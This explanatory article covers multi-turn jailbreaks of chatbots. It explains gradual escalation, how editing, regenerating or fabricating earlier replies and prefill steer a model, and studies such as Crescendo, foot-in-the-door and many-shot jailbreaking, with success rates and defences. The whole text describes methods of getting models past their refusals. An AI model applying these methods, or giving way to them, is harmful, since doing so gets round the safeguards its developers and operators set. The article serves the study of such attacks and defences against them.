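# Steering a chatbot by gradually shifting the conversation and rewriting earlier messages

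## How a chatbot reads a conversation and what a user can change in it

Most current chatbots run on large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict how a given text continues. Such a chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies, and this gives the user a way to steer it. A user who moves toward a request in small steps can sometimes get the chatbot to write something it would have refused at the start. This is called gradual escalation. Many chat products also let the user rewrite an earlier message and restart the conversation from that point, so the user can retry a failed step without starting over.

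Security researchers treat gradual escalation as a form of jailbreak, which means getting a model to produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Some people also do it for fun. Pam (2025), in *Narrative jailbreaking for fun and profit*, shared a December 2024 blog post whose writer makes a game of talking character chatbots out of their roles. The writer notes that these bots have some guardrails against unsafe content and others that keep the bot in character, and the game is to get past the latter. Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, reported on research in *PLOS One* about people who push models to fail out of curiosity, in which the researchers catalogued 35 techniques.

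In December 2024 a commenter on a technology forum, who had been playing the same game, called it a mix of social engineering (manipulating people) and SQL injection (slipping commands into a database through a form field). The commenter wrote that a user can "slowly but surely shift the window of what the bot thinks is 'normal'", and that some platforms let the user rewrite the last message, which gives several attempts at each step. The gradual shift might be enough to change the bot's behavior, with the retries only saving time, or the retries might cause the change and the user only afterwards see it as a gradual shift. Another participant in the discussion had convinced a companion bot's character that a demon had replaced it. The new persona lasted quite a while, but then the bot dropped it in one reply, and nothing the user tried brought it back. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests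 that a bot can revert to its earlier behavior after a user has shifted the conversation.

### One text with role labels

The model itself keeps no memory between turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply). Each time the user sends a message, software around the model combines the instructions of the operator (whoever set up the chatbot), the conversation history (all earlier messages from both sides) and the new message into a single text. OpenAI describes each text-generation request to its models as "independent and stateless". In *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers building on its Claude models, the default is also to send the full history with every request.

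In symbols, the reply in turn $t$ is

$$r_t \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s, q_1, r_1, q_2, r_2, \ldots, q_t)$$

Here $s$ stands for the operator's instructions, $q_i$ for the user's $i$-th message and $r_i$ for the model's reply to it. The model computes $P(\,\cdot \mid \ldots)$, a probability distribution over possible replies, from everything to the right of the bar. The sign $\sim$ means that the software draws one reply from that distribution, usually with some randomness, so the same history can produce a refusal one time and a compliant answer the next. The earlier replies $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ appear to the right of the bar as plain text, with no record of whether the model wrote them.

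The draw happens in small pieces. A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If $h_t$ is short for everything to the right of the bar and $w_k$ is the $k$-th token of the reply, then

$$P(r_t \mid h_t) = \prod_k P(w_k \mid h_t, w_1, \ldots, w_{k-1})$$

Each token depends on the conversation history and on the part of the reply already written. A reply therefore tends to continue as it began, whether as a refusal or as an answer, so whoever writes the opening words can influence the rest. A prefill is text that someone places at the start of the model's reply for the model to continue.

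Role labels make this single text look like a conversation. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts most openly available models, lists three common ones: "system" for the operator's directives, "user", and "assistant" for the model. Before the model runs, a template turns the labelled messages into one sequence of tokens, with special marker tokens at the boundaries. Each model learns its markers in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models built on the same base, use different ones, and a model performs much worse with markers from the wrong template. If the software leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's reply, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The model's ability to tell the user's text from its own therefore depends on a few tokens and what it learned about them in training. That ability seems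 to be unreliable. Willison's *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”* summarises 2026 research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which models failed to distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted user text.

Some newer interfaces store the history on the company's side, so a developer sends only the latest message. OpenAI offers a conversation object that keeps past messages, and lets a developer chain a request to an earlier response by its identifier. Anthropic has a trial feature called message threads, which expire five minutes after their last request. The formula still holds in these cases because the stored messages go back into the model's input. OpenAI's billing reflects this, since a developer who chains responses pays for all the earlier input tokens again at each step.

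### An example: from formal English to slang

Suppose a public library runs a chatbot for its staff and has instructed it to write only in formal English. The bot declines a direct request for a notice in slang. A staff member who still wants one asks for gradually less formal writing, but the fourth request is too big a step and fails. The table shows the conversation history before and after the user rewrites that request.

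| Part of the history | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Write in formal English | Unchanged |
| Turn 1 | Request for a notice of the opening hours; stiff, formal notice | Unchanged |
| Turn 2 | Request for something shorter and warmer; friendly notice with contractions | Unchanged |
| Turn 3 | Request for a version for the teenagers' noticeboard; chatty notice with an exclamation mark | Unchanged |
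| Turn 4 | Request for the notice in full slang; refusal that cites the formal style | Request for the same notice, "a touch more relaxed"; notice with two slang words |

The refusal no longer appears in the right-hand column. When the model writes its reply in turn 5, its input contains an instruction, four requests and four compliant answers. Each answer is a little looser than the one before, and the latest ones no longer follow the instruction. If the user had argued with the refusal instead, it would have stayed in the text and every later reply would have depended on it.

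The example shows the mechanics but doesn't test how strong any safeguard is. The library's rule is a style rule in the instructions, and a model may follow such a rule far less strictly than a refusal its developer trained into it.

### Four operations on the history

In the library example, the chatbot refuses the user's message in turn 4, and the user can then proceed in four ways. Let $h_4$ be the history up to and including that message, and let $r_4$ be the refusal.

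Continuing means sending another message. The next reply comes from $P(\,\cdot \mid h_4, r_4, q_5)$, with the refusal still in the history.

Regenerating means asking for a new reply to the same message. The software discards $r_4$ and samples again from the same distribution, $P(\,\cdot \mid h_4)$, so any difference between the two replies is due to chance.

When a user edits their latest message, a new wording $q_4'$ replaces $q_4$, and the reply comes from $P(\,\cdot \mid s, q_1, r_1, \ldots, r_3, q_4')$. The user can also edit an earlier message, such as the second, which replaces that message and drops everything after it from the model's input. Ably, a company that sells messaging infrastructure to developers, describes the usual design, in which the software stores the conversation as a tree and an edited message or regenerated reply becomes a sibling of the original. The user can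 still access the old branch, but the server sends the model only the messages that lead to the new one.

The user can also alter the model's reply by overwriting $r_4$, or any earlier reply, with their own words. The model then continues from a fabricated history, meaning one that contains replies it never wrote. In the library example, the user could replace the stiff notice in turn 1 with a slangy one, so that the bot appears to have written slang from the beginning. With the other three operations, the model produced every reply in the history.

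All of this assumes that a replaced reply is removed from the model's input. A user of one subscription chat service reported that its "regenerate" button sent the previous reply to the model along with the user's message. In the report's example, a user greets the bot and says that this is their first meeting, and the bot greets the user back. The regenerated reply should also treat this as a first meeting, but with the old reply still in its input, the bot answers that the two have met before. The service was drawing from $P(\,\cdot \mid h_t, r_t)$ where the user expected $P(\,\cdot \mid h_t)$, and the reporter complained that the context became more corrupted with every retry. In the library example, the same fault would leave the refusal in the model's input while the screen showed a clean restart. The user would believe that they had edited the conversation when they had in effect continued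 it, and a researcher who tested retries through that interface would be measuring the effect of continuing.

### Which products allow which operation

Every chat product lets users continue a conversation, and many also let them regenerate a response. Guideflow's *How to retry a response in a chat in Claude.ai* describes a retry button in Anthropic's consumer chatbot. GitHub's *Refining messages and reloading responses in Copilot Chat* (2025) announced that users of the company's coding assistant could regenerate responses, edit messages, and use a switch to compare the versions.

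According to *ChatGPT Quietly Restricts Message Editing to Most Recent Prompt Only*, published on a minor site, ChatGPT users could once edit any message in a conversation, but OpenAI's help page for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 now limits editing to the latest message and retrying to the latest reply. Complaints in *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses*, a thread on OpenAI's own forum, are consistent with this report, although one participant reported being able to edit freely in the mobile app.

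A user can probably get around the restriction on editing with a few extra clicks, by branching the conversation. OpenAI added branching to ChatGPT in September 2025. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature* (2025) explains that a user can pick any message and open a new chat that contains the history up to that message. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has added a great new feature* describes the same steps, starting from one of ChatGPT's replies. In the library example, a user who branches after the third reply and types a gentler fourth message has exactly the history in the right-hand column of the table. This workaround assumes that both features still work as these accounts describe them.

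Few consumer chatbots let users edit the model's replies. Bits and Bobs' *A feature I desperately want* (2025) complained that none of the main chatbots offered this. It guessed that companies find the feature too niche and too confusing, since it would be technically easy to add when the whole chat already goes to the model each time. Tools for developers and enthusiasts do offer it. In *Please enable back editing and deleting AI prompts in AI Studio*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a reply confirms that users of AI Studio, Google's workbench for trying out its models, can edit both their prompts and the model's responses. LibreChat's *Message actions* describes an open-source chat interface with an edit button on the assistant's replies, next to buttons for forking and regenerating.

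Developers who call a model directly from their own software can perform all four operations, because they compose the conversation history. Anthropic tells developers that they may write earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using Claude's replies. OpenAI's *Conversation state* gives an example, using a knock-knock joke, under the heading "Manually construct a past conversation". Developers can also change one reply in the middle of a conversation and keep everything after it, which the edit button in a chat product does not normally allow.

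The one clear restriction at this level is on prefill. Anthropic accepts it only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models. On all later models, a request that ends with an assistant message returns an error, though a developer can still write assistant messages earlier in the conversation. No such rule can be enforced on an open model that runs on the user's own machine. Hugging Face documents one setting for prefilling replies and another for prefilling the separate reasoning text that some models write before they answer.

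How much of the history a person can rewrite therefore depends on their access to the chatbot. A visitor to the library's website can change only what the library's software allows, while the library, or an attacker with a key to the developer interface, can change the entire history.

These functions have legitimate uses. GitHub recommends editing to fix typos, add context without starting over, and try different phrasings. In *Is it just me, or did the 'edit answer option' disappear?*, T_Vu describes pasting a corrected version over a reply in AI Studio when the model has misunderstood a task, to avoid explaining it again. Bits and Bobs describes wanting to remove dead ends and odd suppositions before they spoil the rest of the conversation. Developers write assistant messages to show a model the kind of answer they want, and they have used prefill to make a reply start in a fixed format.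 A library user who edits a message to clarify a request uses the same function as one who edits it to get round a refusal, and the resulting history looks equally ordinary in both cases.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A language model trained only on general text does not consistently refuse any kind of request. Developers add refusals later through refusal training, in which they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using requests it should decline paired with the refusals they want. They may also let the model answer such requests, score the answers, and adjust the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Both methods raise the probability of a refusal given certain histories, but neither installs a rule that the software checks before each answer. An operator can add a separate program, not covered by the formula,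 that inspects the conversation and blocks it.

Since the refusal is a matter of probability, researchers measure jailbreaks by counting. They take a set of $N$ test requests that a model ought to refuse, run an attack on each, and have a judge, often another language model, rule on whether the model gave the refused content. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the judge says yes:

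$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i$$

where $J_i$ is 1 if the judge rules that the attack on request $i$ succeeded and 0 if not.

An attack success rate means little without the search budget, meaning the number of turns, retries and restarts the attacker gets. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, ran an automated attack called X-Teaming on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test requests. With five turns per request, the attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 13.8% of cases (22 requests). Continuing the failed conversations for another five turns raised the rate for the same model to 22.0% (35 requests). The rate also depends on the attack and the model. In five turns, a different attack called ActorBreaker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna in only 8.2% of cases, while X-Teaming succeeded against Meta's older Llama-3.3-70B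 in 80.5%.

Figures like these show that attacks over several turns work, and that they work better with more turns, but the reason is unclear. Extra turns lengthen the history and give the attacker more tries, so either half of the forum commenter's description could account for the rise in success.

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why this steering works. The first, which the Crescendo study of gradual escalation made prominent, is that the accumulated conversation changes what the model treats as normal through in-context learning, in which the text in front of the model alters its behaviour without changing its weights. The second is the number of attempts, since every retry, rewrite or restart produces another reply, and even an unlikely one will turn up if the user tries often enough. The third is that the model treats the history as a true record of what it has said,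 although the user can select, remove or invent the messages in it. The fourth is that refusal training has consisted mostly of short exchanges, so the habit of refusing is weak in long conversations, which were rare in training.

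## The view that the accumulated conversation changes what the model treats as normal

According to the first explanation, the forum commenter's account is literally true: each step changes the text the model is given, and the changed text makes the next step look ordinary. The best-known case for this explanation comes from three Microsoft researchers, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024). *Great, Now Write an Article About That* introduced an attack called Crescendo and attributed its success to language models' tendency to continue patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text they wrote themselves.

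A Crescendo conversation opens with a general question that any chatbot would answer. Each later request goes a little further and refers to what the model has just written, so the user rarely has to name the content the model would refuse. According to the researchers, the model's own related text builds up in the history until it outweighs the model's refusal training. Two of them, Russinovich and Salem (2025), restated the idea a year later in *Crescendo*, writing that no single message tricks the model, which "is conditioned by the conversation" until the refused content looks like the natural next thing to write.

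A language model's task is to continue text, so it tends to carry on a conversation in the same manner. Researchers tested an automated version of Crescendo on models of its time, running it ten times on each of 50 harmful requests, with up to ten turns per run. On average, it succeeded in 56.2% of runs against OpenAI's GPT-4 and 82.6% against Google's Gemini Pro. However, the tool could withdraw a refused question and rephrase it, so these rates combine the effect of the conversation with the effect of trying again. In June 2025, the security company NeuralTrust disclosed Echo Chamber, a later variant of gradual escalation.

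### A test with swear words

To isolate the effect of the conversation, Russinovich and colleagues measured probabilities inside Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model whose weights are public. Their target was mild, a paragraph containing a swear word, and a series of three requests reliably produced it. The first request asked for a short history of English profanity, and the second for a short history of one particular swear word. The third asked for a paragraph using "it".

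Llama 2 usually began a refusal with "I", as in an apology, and an acceptance with "Sure", so the researchers used the probabilities of these two opening words to estimate how likely it was to refuse or comply. They then left out or reworded individual requests.

| Requests in the conversation | Chance that the model complies with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First, second | 99.99% |
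| Second, third | 17.3% |
| First, second, third | 99.9% |
| First, second, third reworded to name the swear word | Under 1% |

Adding the first request multiplied the odds of compliance with the second by about 17,000 and with the third by nearly 5,000. The odds here are the chance that the model complies divided by the chance that it doesn't.

The difference is even larger in the last row, where the odds fall by a factor of roughly 100,000 or more although only the wording of the final message has changed from the row above. Russinovich and colleagues take this as evidence that building on the model's own text helps. But it also creates a problem for their explanation, because if two turns about profanity had changed what the model treated as normal, a plain request for the swear word should have been more likely to succeed too. Llama 2 apparently still reacted to the sensitive term in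 the latest message, and the earlier turns helped only a request that could avoid the term by referring back to them.

The researchers also tested which part of the model's own text mattered. They took the reply just before the third request, fed it in one sentence at a time, and measured the chance of compliance after each. The chance rose as the related text grew, stalling only where the model had mentioned again that the word was controversial. The fourth sentence contributed most, but the chance still reached 100% when the researchers removed it, and removing other influential sentences gave similar results. This is good evidence for accumulation, at least in this example, because no single sentence was necessary for the effect and the reminder of the controversy interrupted the rise.

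Another of their tests provides weaker evidence. They gave Llama 2 a friendly line addressed to a man called Frank, added angrier and angrier lines, and watched the probability of a particular insult rise. That probability would rise in any language model, even one with no refusal training, because angry dialogue often contains swearing. The test shows that the model follows patterns in the text, but not that those patterns overcome a refusal.

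All of this evidence comes from one old model and one mild example. The measure is also indirect, since a reply that opens with "Sure" can still omit the requested content. None of the five conversations in the table opens with an unrelated question, so the effect of the topic can't be separated from the effect of having an earlier, friendly turn. Newer models also seem much harder to steer. In the tests described earlier, the X-Teaming attack succeeded far less often against GPT-5.6 Luna than against the older Llama-3.3-70B, so the near-certain compliance in the swear-word test is a poor guide to current systems.

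### The comparison with the foot-in-the-door effect

Psychologists have found that people who have agreed to a small request are more likely to agree to a larger one, which they call the foot-in-the-door effect. In an experiment Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966, people who had first displayed a small sign supporting safe driving were much more willing to put up a far bigger, more obtrusive one. Russinovich and colleagues noted that Crescendo resembles this tactic.

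Other researchers have treated the human effect as an explanation for the models' behavior. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Foot In The Door*, argued that a model facing a harmful question experiences a form of cognitive dissonance, the tension people feel when their attitudes and actions conflict. They drew on self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their own attitudes from what they have done. Someone who has helped once concludes that they are willing to help, and refusing the next request would conflict with that conclusion. Wang and colleagues built an attack on this idea that splits a refused question into smaller ones. Across eight models and 60 harmful questions, it succeeded 83.9% of the time on average, while asking directly succeeded at most 15% of the time on any model. The results show that stepwise requests worked on the models of early 2024, but not whether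 dissonance was the reason, because the researchers recorded only whether the models answered.

A later attack, *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), applies the same principle through twelve increasingly harmful requests for each target. Its reported success rates averaged 94% and 91% on two collections of harmful requests, across seven models that included GPT-4o. The attack also adds an intermediate step after a refusal and presses the model to stay consistent with the conversation. Without these parts, success fell from 98% to 59% against Llama 3 8B and from 92% to 75% against Llama 3.1 8B. Small steps and pressure for consistency therefore seem to help, although the intermediate steps also give the attacker extra tries.

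Weng and colleagues describe "self-corruption", in which the model's own replies gradually weaken its safeguards. Their evidence is that the average harmfulness of the replies rose from 2.32 to 4.23 on a five-point scale over the conversation. But the requests also became more harmful at each step, so a model that simply answered them would show the same rise even if its safeguards had not weakened. The researchers call their analysis preliminary and leave why it happens to future work.

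The cleanest comparison of a request with and without a smaller one before it comes from Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, a group that includes the persuasion researcher Robert Cialdini. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), they asked GPT-4o mini to insult the user. It complied 19% of the time when asked directly and 100% of the time when it had first agreed to use a milder insult. In a larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), they tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all of which write out some reasoning before they answer. They asked these models for instructions for making regulated substances. In a pool of 18,000 conversations, the models complied with 47% of direct requests and 83% of requests made after they had answered an easier, related question.

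So the effect still appears in fairly recent models, but it is less clear that it has the same cause as in people. In the examples that Meincke and colleagues published, the direct request opens the conversation, while the other version comes after a complete question and answer on a similar subject. The second version therefore adds related text as well as an earlier agreement, and either could raise compliance. The researchers say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models. They think it most likely that models learned from human text how people tend to respond to such social cues, and that training on human ratings then rewarded cooperative replies. They also warn against using their results to rank the seven principles, since the size of each effect depended heavily on the wording.

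There are stronger reasons to doubt the human analogy. Self-perception theory depends on a person remembering that they agreed, and a chatbot has only the text of the conversation. Weng and colleagues took conversations that had worked on Llama 3.1 8B, including its replies, and gave them to other models. The final request succeeded 76% of the time on Mistral 7B, 74% on Qwen 2 7B and 70% on GPT-4o mini, even though Llama had written all the earlier replies. When the attack adapted to each of these models directly, it succeeded roughly 95% of the time. Tailoring the conversation to the model therefore helps, but the attack can work without the model having agreed to anything earlier.

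The swear-word test also fits the analogy poorly. The two versions of the third request asked for the same paragraph and followed the same agreements. A drive for consistency should have helped both, but only the version that avoided the word benefited. The foot-in-the-door effect usefully describes how compliance changes over a conversation, and it led researchers to effective attacks, but the evidence better fits the explanation that the model continues the text it has been given.

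### Many-shot jailbreaking and its power law

This view relies on in-context learning, which happens in everyday use. If a user shows a chatbot several customer questions, each with a one-line answer, the chatbot will probably answer the next question in one line too. In 2024 Anthropic published a study of what happens when the examples show an assistant answering requests it should refuse.

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled the input with a long fabricated history of questions and compliant answers, written by another model, and put the real request at the end. Five of these question-and-answer pairs, or "shots", had no effect on Claude 2.0 in the tasks they tested, but 256 worked consistently. The attack also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, and about 128 shots were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answers in a test of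 malicious personality traits.

The researchers found that the effect grows in a regular way. If $n$ is the number of examples, then on average

$$-\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ examples}) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The left side is zero when the harmful reply is certain and grows as the reply becomes less likely. $C$ sets how unlikely the reply is at the start, $\alpha$ sets how quickly further examples make it likelier, and $K$ is the amount that remains no matter how many examples the attacker adds. This kind of relationship is called a power law. When $K$ is zero, it appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes.

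The same kind of curve appeared on harmless tasks such as trivia and commonsense questions, where more examples made correct answers more likely. This similarity is the main reason to think the jailbreak relies on ordinary in-context learning. The evidence is indirect, since different processes can produce similar curves, and Anil and colleagues present the shared mechanism as a hypothesis.

The power law also shows why refusal training helped less than it seemed to. Both ordinary safety training and training aimed at this attack raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ almost unchanged. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $K$ is zero, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $C$ is 4.6. The harmful reply then has a probability of about 1% with one example and reaches 50% at about 44 examples. If training doubles $C$ to 9.2, the probability with one example falls about a hundredfold, to about 0.01%, but the attacker needs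 only four times as many examples, about 176, to reach 50%. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, says that this kind of training merely delayed the jailbreak.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in a newer model. The paper compares two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with only general training and one that Meta had also trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The extra training made harmful behaviour less likely at the start, but the model could still learn it from examples in its input. Llama 3.1 8B is a small open model, so the result doesn't show whether the safety training of the largest current models has the same weakness.

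It is unclear how much many-shot jailbreaking reveals about gradual escalation. The examples in a many-shot attack are fabricated, arrive all at once and already contain content the model would normally refuse, whereas the turns of a Crescendo conversation are real and mostly innocent. When Russinovich and colleagues compared the two attacks on GPT-4, Crescendo succeeded in 56.2% of runs with at most ten turns, and their own version of many-shot jailbreaking succeeded in 37.0% with 100 examples. If each example simply added to the effect, ten mostly innocent turns should work much less well than 100 harmful examples. Either each well-chosen turn has a far larger effect, or Crescendo benefits from something else, such as adapting to the model's replies and retrying.

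The two studies also found different effects of model size. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models learned faster from harmful examples. If Crescendo relied on the same ability, larger models should be easier to steer, but Russinovich and colleagues found almost no difference between the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. That comparison covers only two models and 15 tasks, so it is weak evidence against a shared mechanism.

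One result by Anil and colleagues does seem to apply to gradual escalation. When all the examples were about discrimination, the attack failed on requests about deception. When the examples came from every category except deception, it worked as well as with examples about deception itself. The model apparently infers a general habit of answering anything from varied examples, but only a habit limited to their subject from narrow ones. If gradual escalation works the same way, a conversation that stays on one subject should make the model refuse less often on that subject and have little effect on others.

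### Odds that shift with each turn

The idea that a conversation changes what the model treats as normal can be put more precisely in terms of evidence. Suppose a model has to judge whether slang fits the present conversation. It starts with some expectation from its training and instructions, and each turn counts as evidence for or against. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, tells it how to combine the two. In logarithms the rule becomes a sum:

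$$\log \frac{P(c \mid h)}{P(c' \mid h)} = \log \frac{P(c)}{P(c')} + \log \frac{P(h \mid c)}{P(h \mid c')}$$

Here $c$ means that slang fits, $c'$ means that it doesn't, and $h$ is the conversation history. The left side is the logarithm of the odds that slang fits after the model has read the history. The first term on the right is the logarithm of the starting odds, known as the prior. The second is the evidence in the history, which depends on how much more likely that history is if slang fits than if it doesn't.

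In the library example, suppose the instruction to write formal English sets the odds that slang fits the conversation at 1:99. Each turn produces a slightly looser notice, and suppose such a turn is three times as likely in a conversation where slang fits as in one where it doesn't. Each turn then triples the odds.

| Turns so far | Odds that slang fits | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:99 | 1% |
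| 1 | 3:99 | 3% |
| 2 | 9:99 | 8% |
| 3 | 27:99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81:99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243:99 | 71% |

Each turn supplies the same amount of evidence, but the probability rises slowly at first and then quickly. The first two turns add about 7 percentage points and the last two add about 50. To the user, the bot therefore seems to resist for a while and then give way suddenly.

In this example, editing also matters because rewriting the message that caused a refusal removes evidence that slang doesn't fit. If the refusal stays in the history and counts as much as one of the looser notices, it cuts the odds after five such notices from 243:99 to 81:99, and the probability from 71% to 45%.

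Stricter training lowers the starting odds, but a long enough conversation makes up for it. With starting odds of 1:9,999, about a hundred times lower than before, the probability passes 50% in the ninth turn instead of the fifth. This is the same weakness seen in the power law, since training changes where the model starts but not the effect of each further example. Anil and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues that if models really do Bayesian inference over their input, then for any behaviour a model is capable of, some long enough prompt will bring it out.

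Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested whether models update this way in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed three small open models up to 128 question-and-answer pairs in which an assistant took on a personality, such as a narcissistic or nihilistic one, then measured how likely each model was to answer a new yes-or-no question in character. The probability followed the S-shaped curve that the table suggests, rising slowly at first, then suddenly, before levelling off. For their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, a formula that adds the evidence to the prior predicted these probabilities closely, with a correlation of 0.98 on data the researchers had held back.

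However, the held-back data came from the same personalities. The researchers were also shifting the model's internal activity directly, and they held back the results for some strengths of that shift. The correlation therefore measures how well the formula fills in gaps between known results. It doesn't show that the formula could predict a different kind of conversation.

Bigelow and colleagues also found that each new example counts for less than the one before, so evidence adds up more slowly than in the table. Suppose the total evidence grows with the square root of the number of turns, and the first turn still triples the odds. Five turns then bring the library bot to only about 10%, and it takes 25 turns to reach 71%. The square root is again only an illustration, but it shows how much the prediction depends on how quickly evidence adds up.

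A good fit doesn't prove that the model performs Bayesian inference. Arora and colleagues compared a Bayesian formula with the power law and two other formulas on small models they had trained on artificial data. All four fitted the full curves about equally well, but the Bayesian formula was better at predicting the rest of a curve from the first 5% of its points, with an average relative error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law. Other researchers think that in-context learning works more like a miniature training process inside the model, or that models use different methods for different tasks. The Bayesian account may describe the behaviour well even if one of these other explanations is right about the mechanism.

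The larger problem with applying these experiments to gradual escalation is that they used many examples of the same kind. In a real conversation every turn is different, and no one knows in advance how much evidence each one supplies. The swear-word results can fit the Bayesian picture if the first request was enormously informative and naming the word counted just as strongly in the other direction. But choosing these values after seeing the results could make almost any outcome fit. A proper test would estimate the effect of each step separately and then predict the outcome of a new sequence. The existing studies support belief updating from repeated examples and make it plausible that the same thing happens in gradual escalation, but they did not test this.

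### Safeguards that follow from this view

If the accumulated text causes the problem, one answer is to have a separate filter judge the reply without the conversation that led up to it. Output filters caught some of the content in the Crescendo tests on Google's Gemini service, but they miss a lot. Weng and colleagues found that their attack still succeeded 78% to 84% of the time when they added Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to flag unsafe text. They suspected that the gradual rise in harmfulness had helped the content get past it.

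Developers can also add text to counteract the attack. Russinovich and Salem report that adding a reminder to behave ethically to every message lowered Crescendo's success on some tasks, but the attack often still worked, especially with more turns or more chances to backtrack. Anil and colleagues tested two defenses against a many-shot attack with 205 examples. Placing examples of refusals before the prompt cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 54%, while written warnings before and after the prompt cut it to 2%. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the view, in which every example counts as one vote, because short warnings outweighed more than two hundred examples. The second warning's position at the end of the input may have helped, since Russinovich and colleagues suggest that models give extra weight to recent text.

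Russinovich and colleagues also propose training models on Crescendo conversations. The many-shot results suggest that such training could make escalation take longer without stopping it, although none of these studies tested it on real escalating conversations. Reducing the model's sensitivity to its context would address the cause more directly, but Anil and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to block harmful in-context learning without damaging the useful kind. A library relies on the useful kind when it teaches its chatbot a house style with a few sample notices.

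## The view that success comes from repeated attempts, and what rewriting adds

According to the second explanation, gradual escalation works because a user who keeps trying will sometimes find a request that succeeds. If this is right, the conversation need not change what the model treats as normal. The user keeps the helpful replies and discards the failed attempts, so the remaining conversation looks like a smooth progression.

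In their manual tests of Crescendo, Russinovich and colleagues allowed up to four attempts per task. In most of these attempts, they edited and resubmitted any question the model refused, using the edit buttons in ChatGPT and Gemini. Where a chat service had no such button, they started a new chat. When a judge model detects a refusal, their automated tool deletes the refused question from the target model's history but keeps it in its own record, so the attacking model can learn from the failure. The tool can do this up to ten times in a run.

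Rewriting a refused message lets the user try again from the same point in the conversation and removes the refusal from the text the model reads. Arguing with the bot leaves the refusal in that text, and opening a new chat means repeating the earlier steps.

### Four steps at 30% each

Suppose the staff member in the library example needs the bot to accept four requests in a row, each for a slightly looser notice, and the bot accepts each one with 30% probability. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so a refusal doesn't change the next attempt's chance of working. This assumption leaves out the effect of the history's content in order to isolate the value of extra attempts.

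With one try at each step, the chance of getting through all four is $0.3^4 = 0.0081$, or about 0.8%.

Now give the staff member 20 messages. If they open a new chat after every refusal, they need four acceptances in a row somewhere among the 20, which happens about 10% of the time. If they edit the refused message instead, they keep the steps they have already completed. The chance that five tries at one step all fail is $0.7^5$, or about 17%, so with up to five tries at each step the chance of completing all four is

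$$(1 - 0.7^5)^4 \approx 0.83^4 \approx 0.48$$

| What the user does after a refusal | Chance of completing all four steps |
|---|---|
| Gives up | 0.8% |
| Opens a new chat, 20 messages in total | 10% |
| Edits the refused message, up to five tries per step | 48% |
| Edits the refused message, 20 tries shared freely among the steps | 89% |

The last row is higher because the user can use tries left over from an easy step on a harder one. With no limit on messages, a user who edits needs about 13 messages on average to finish, and a user who opens new chats needs about 175. Editing takes fewer because the four requests can succeed one at a time, while new chats require all four to succeed in the same run.

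Real attempts are probably correlated, since a model that has refused a request will often refuse a similar one for the same reason. Suppose the 30% is an average over two equally common kinds of step, easy ones that the bot accepts 55% of the time and hard ones that it accepts 5% of the time. The chance of completing all four steps without retries is still 0.8%. But the chance of passing a step within five tries falls from 83% to 60%, and the chance of completing all four falls from 48% to 13%. If the bot always gives the same answer to a given request, retrying doesn't help unless the user changes the request enough to get a different answer.

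*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a paper on attacks that make many tries and keep the first success, applies the same point to measurement. A success rate over $N$ tries is meaningful only if the tries differ, which requires randomness in the prompts, or in the target model and its defences. Regenerating a reply relies entirely on the service's randomness, but a user who edits can also vary the request.

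### How success grows with repeated sampling

The cleanest evidence on repeated attempts comes from a test without any conversation. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one reply per request, none of their three judging methods found a success. When they generated 100 replies per request, the equivalent of pressing a regenerate button 99 times, a judge model found at least one success for 50% of the requests. A cruder method, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave 100%, although some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

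Even the 50% may be too high, because a judge's mistakes also accumulate. A judge that checks every reply and wrongly counts one refusal in 100 as a success will report at least one false success in 63% of batches of 100 refusals. Still, the experiment shows that a single refusal reveals little about what a model will do if someone keeps asking. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting safety-test failures over repeated tries as well as on the first one.

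Current models also answer inconsistently near the border of what they refuse. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave about 7,000 benign or controversial prompts to six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Jordan then asked for four fresh replies to each prompt a model had refused. Between 9 and 144 of each model's refused prompts got a mixture of refusals and other replies. Jordan did not repeat the openly harmful prompts, so the result doesn't show how often persistence succeeds with those prompts.

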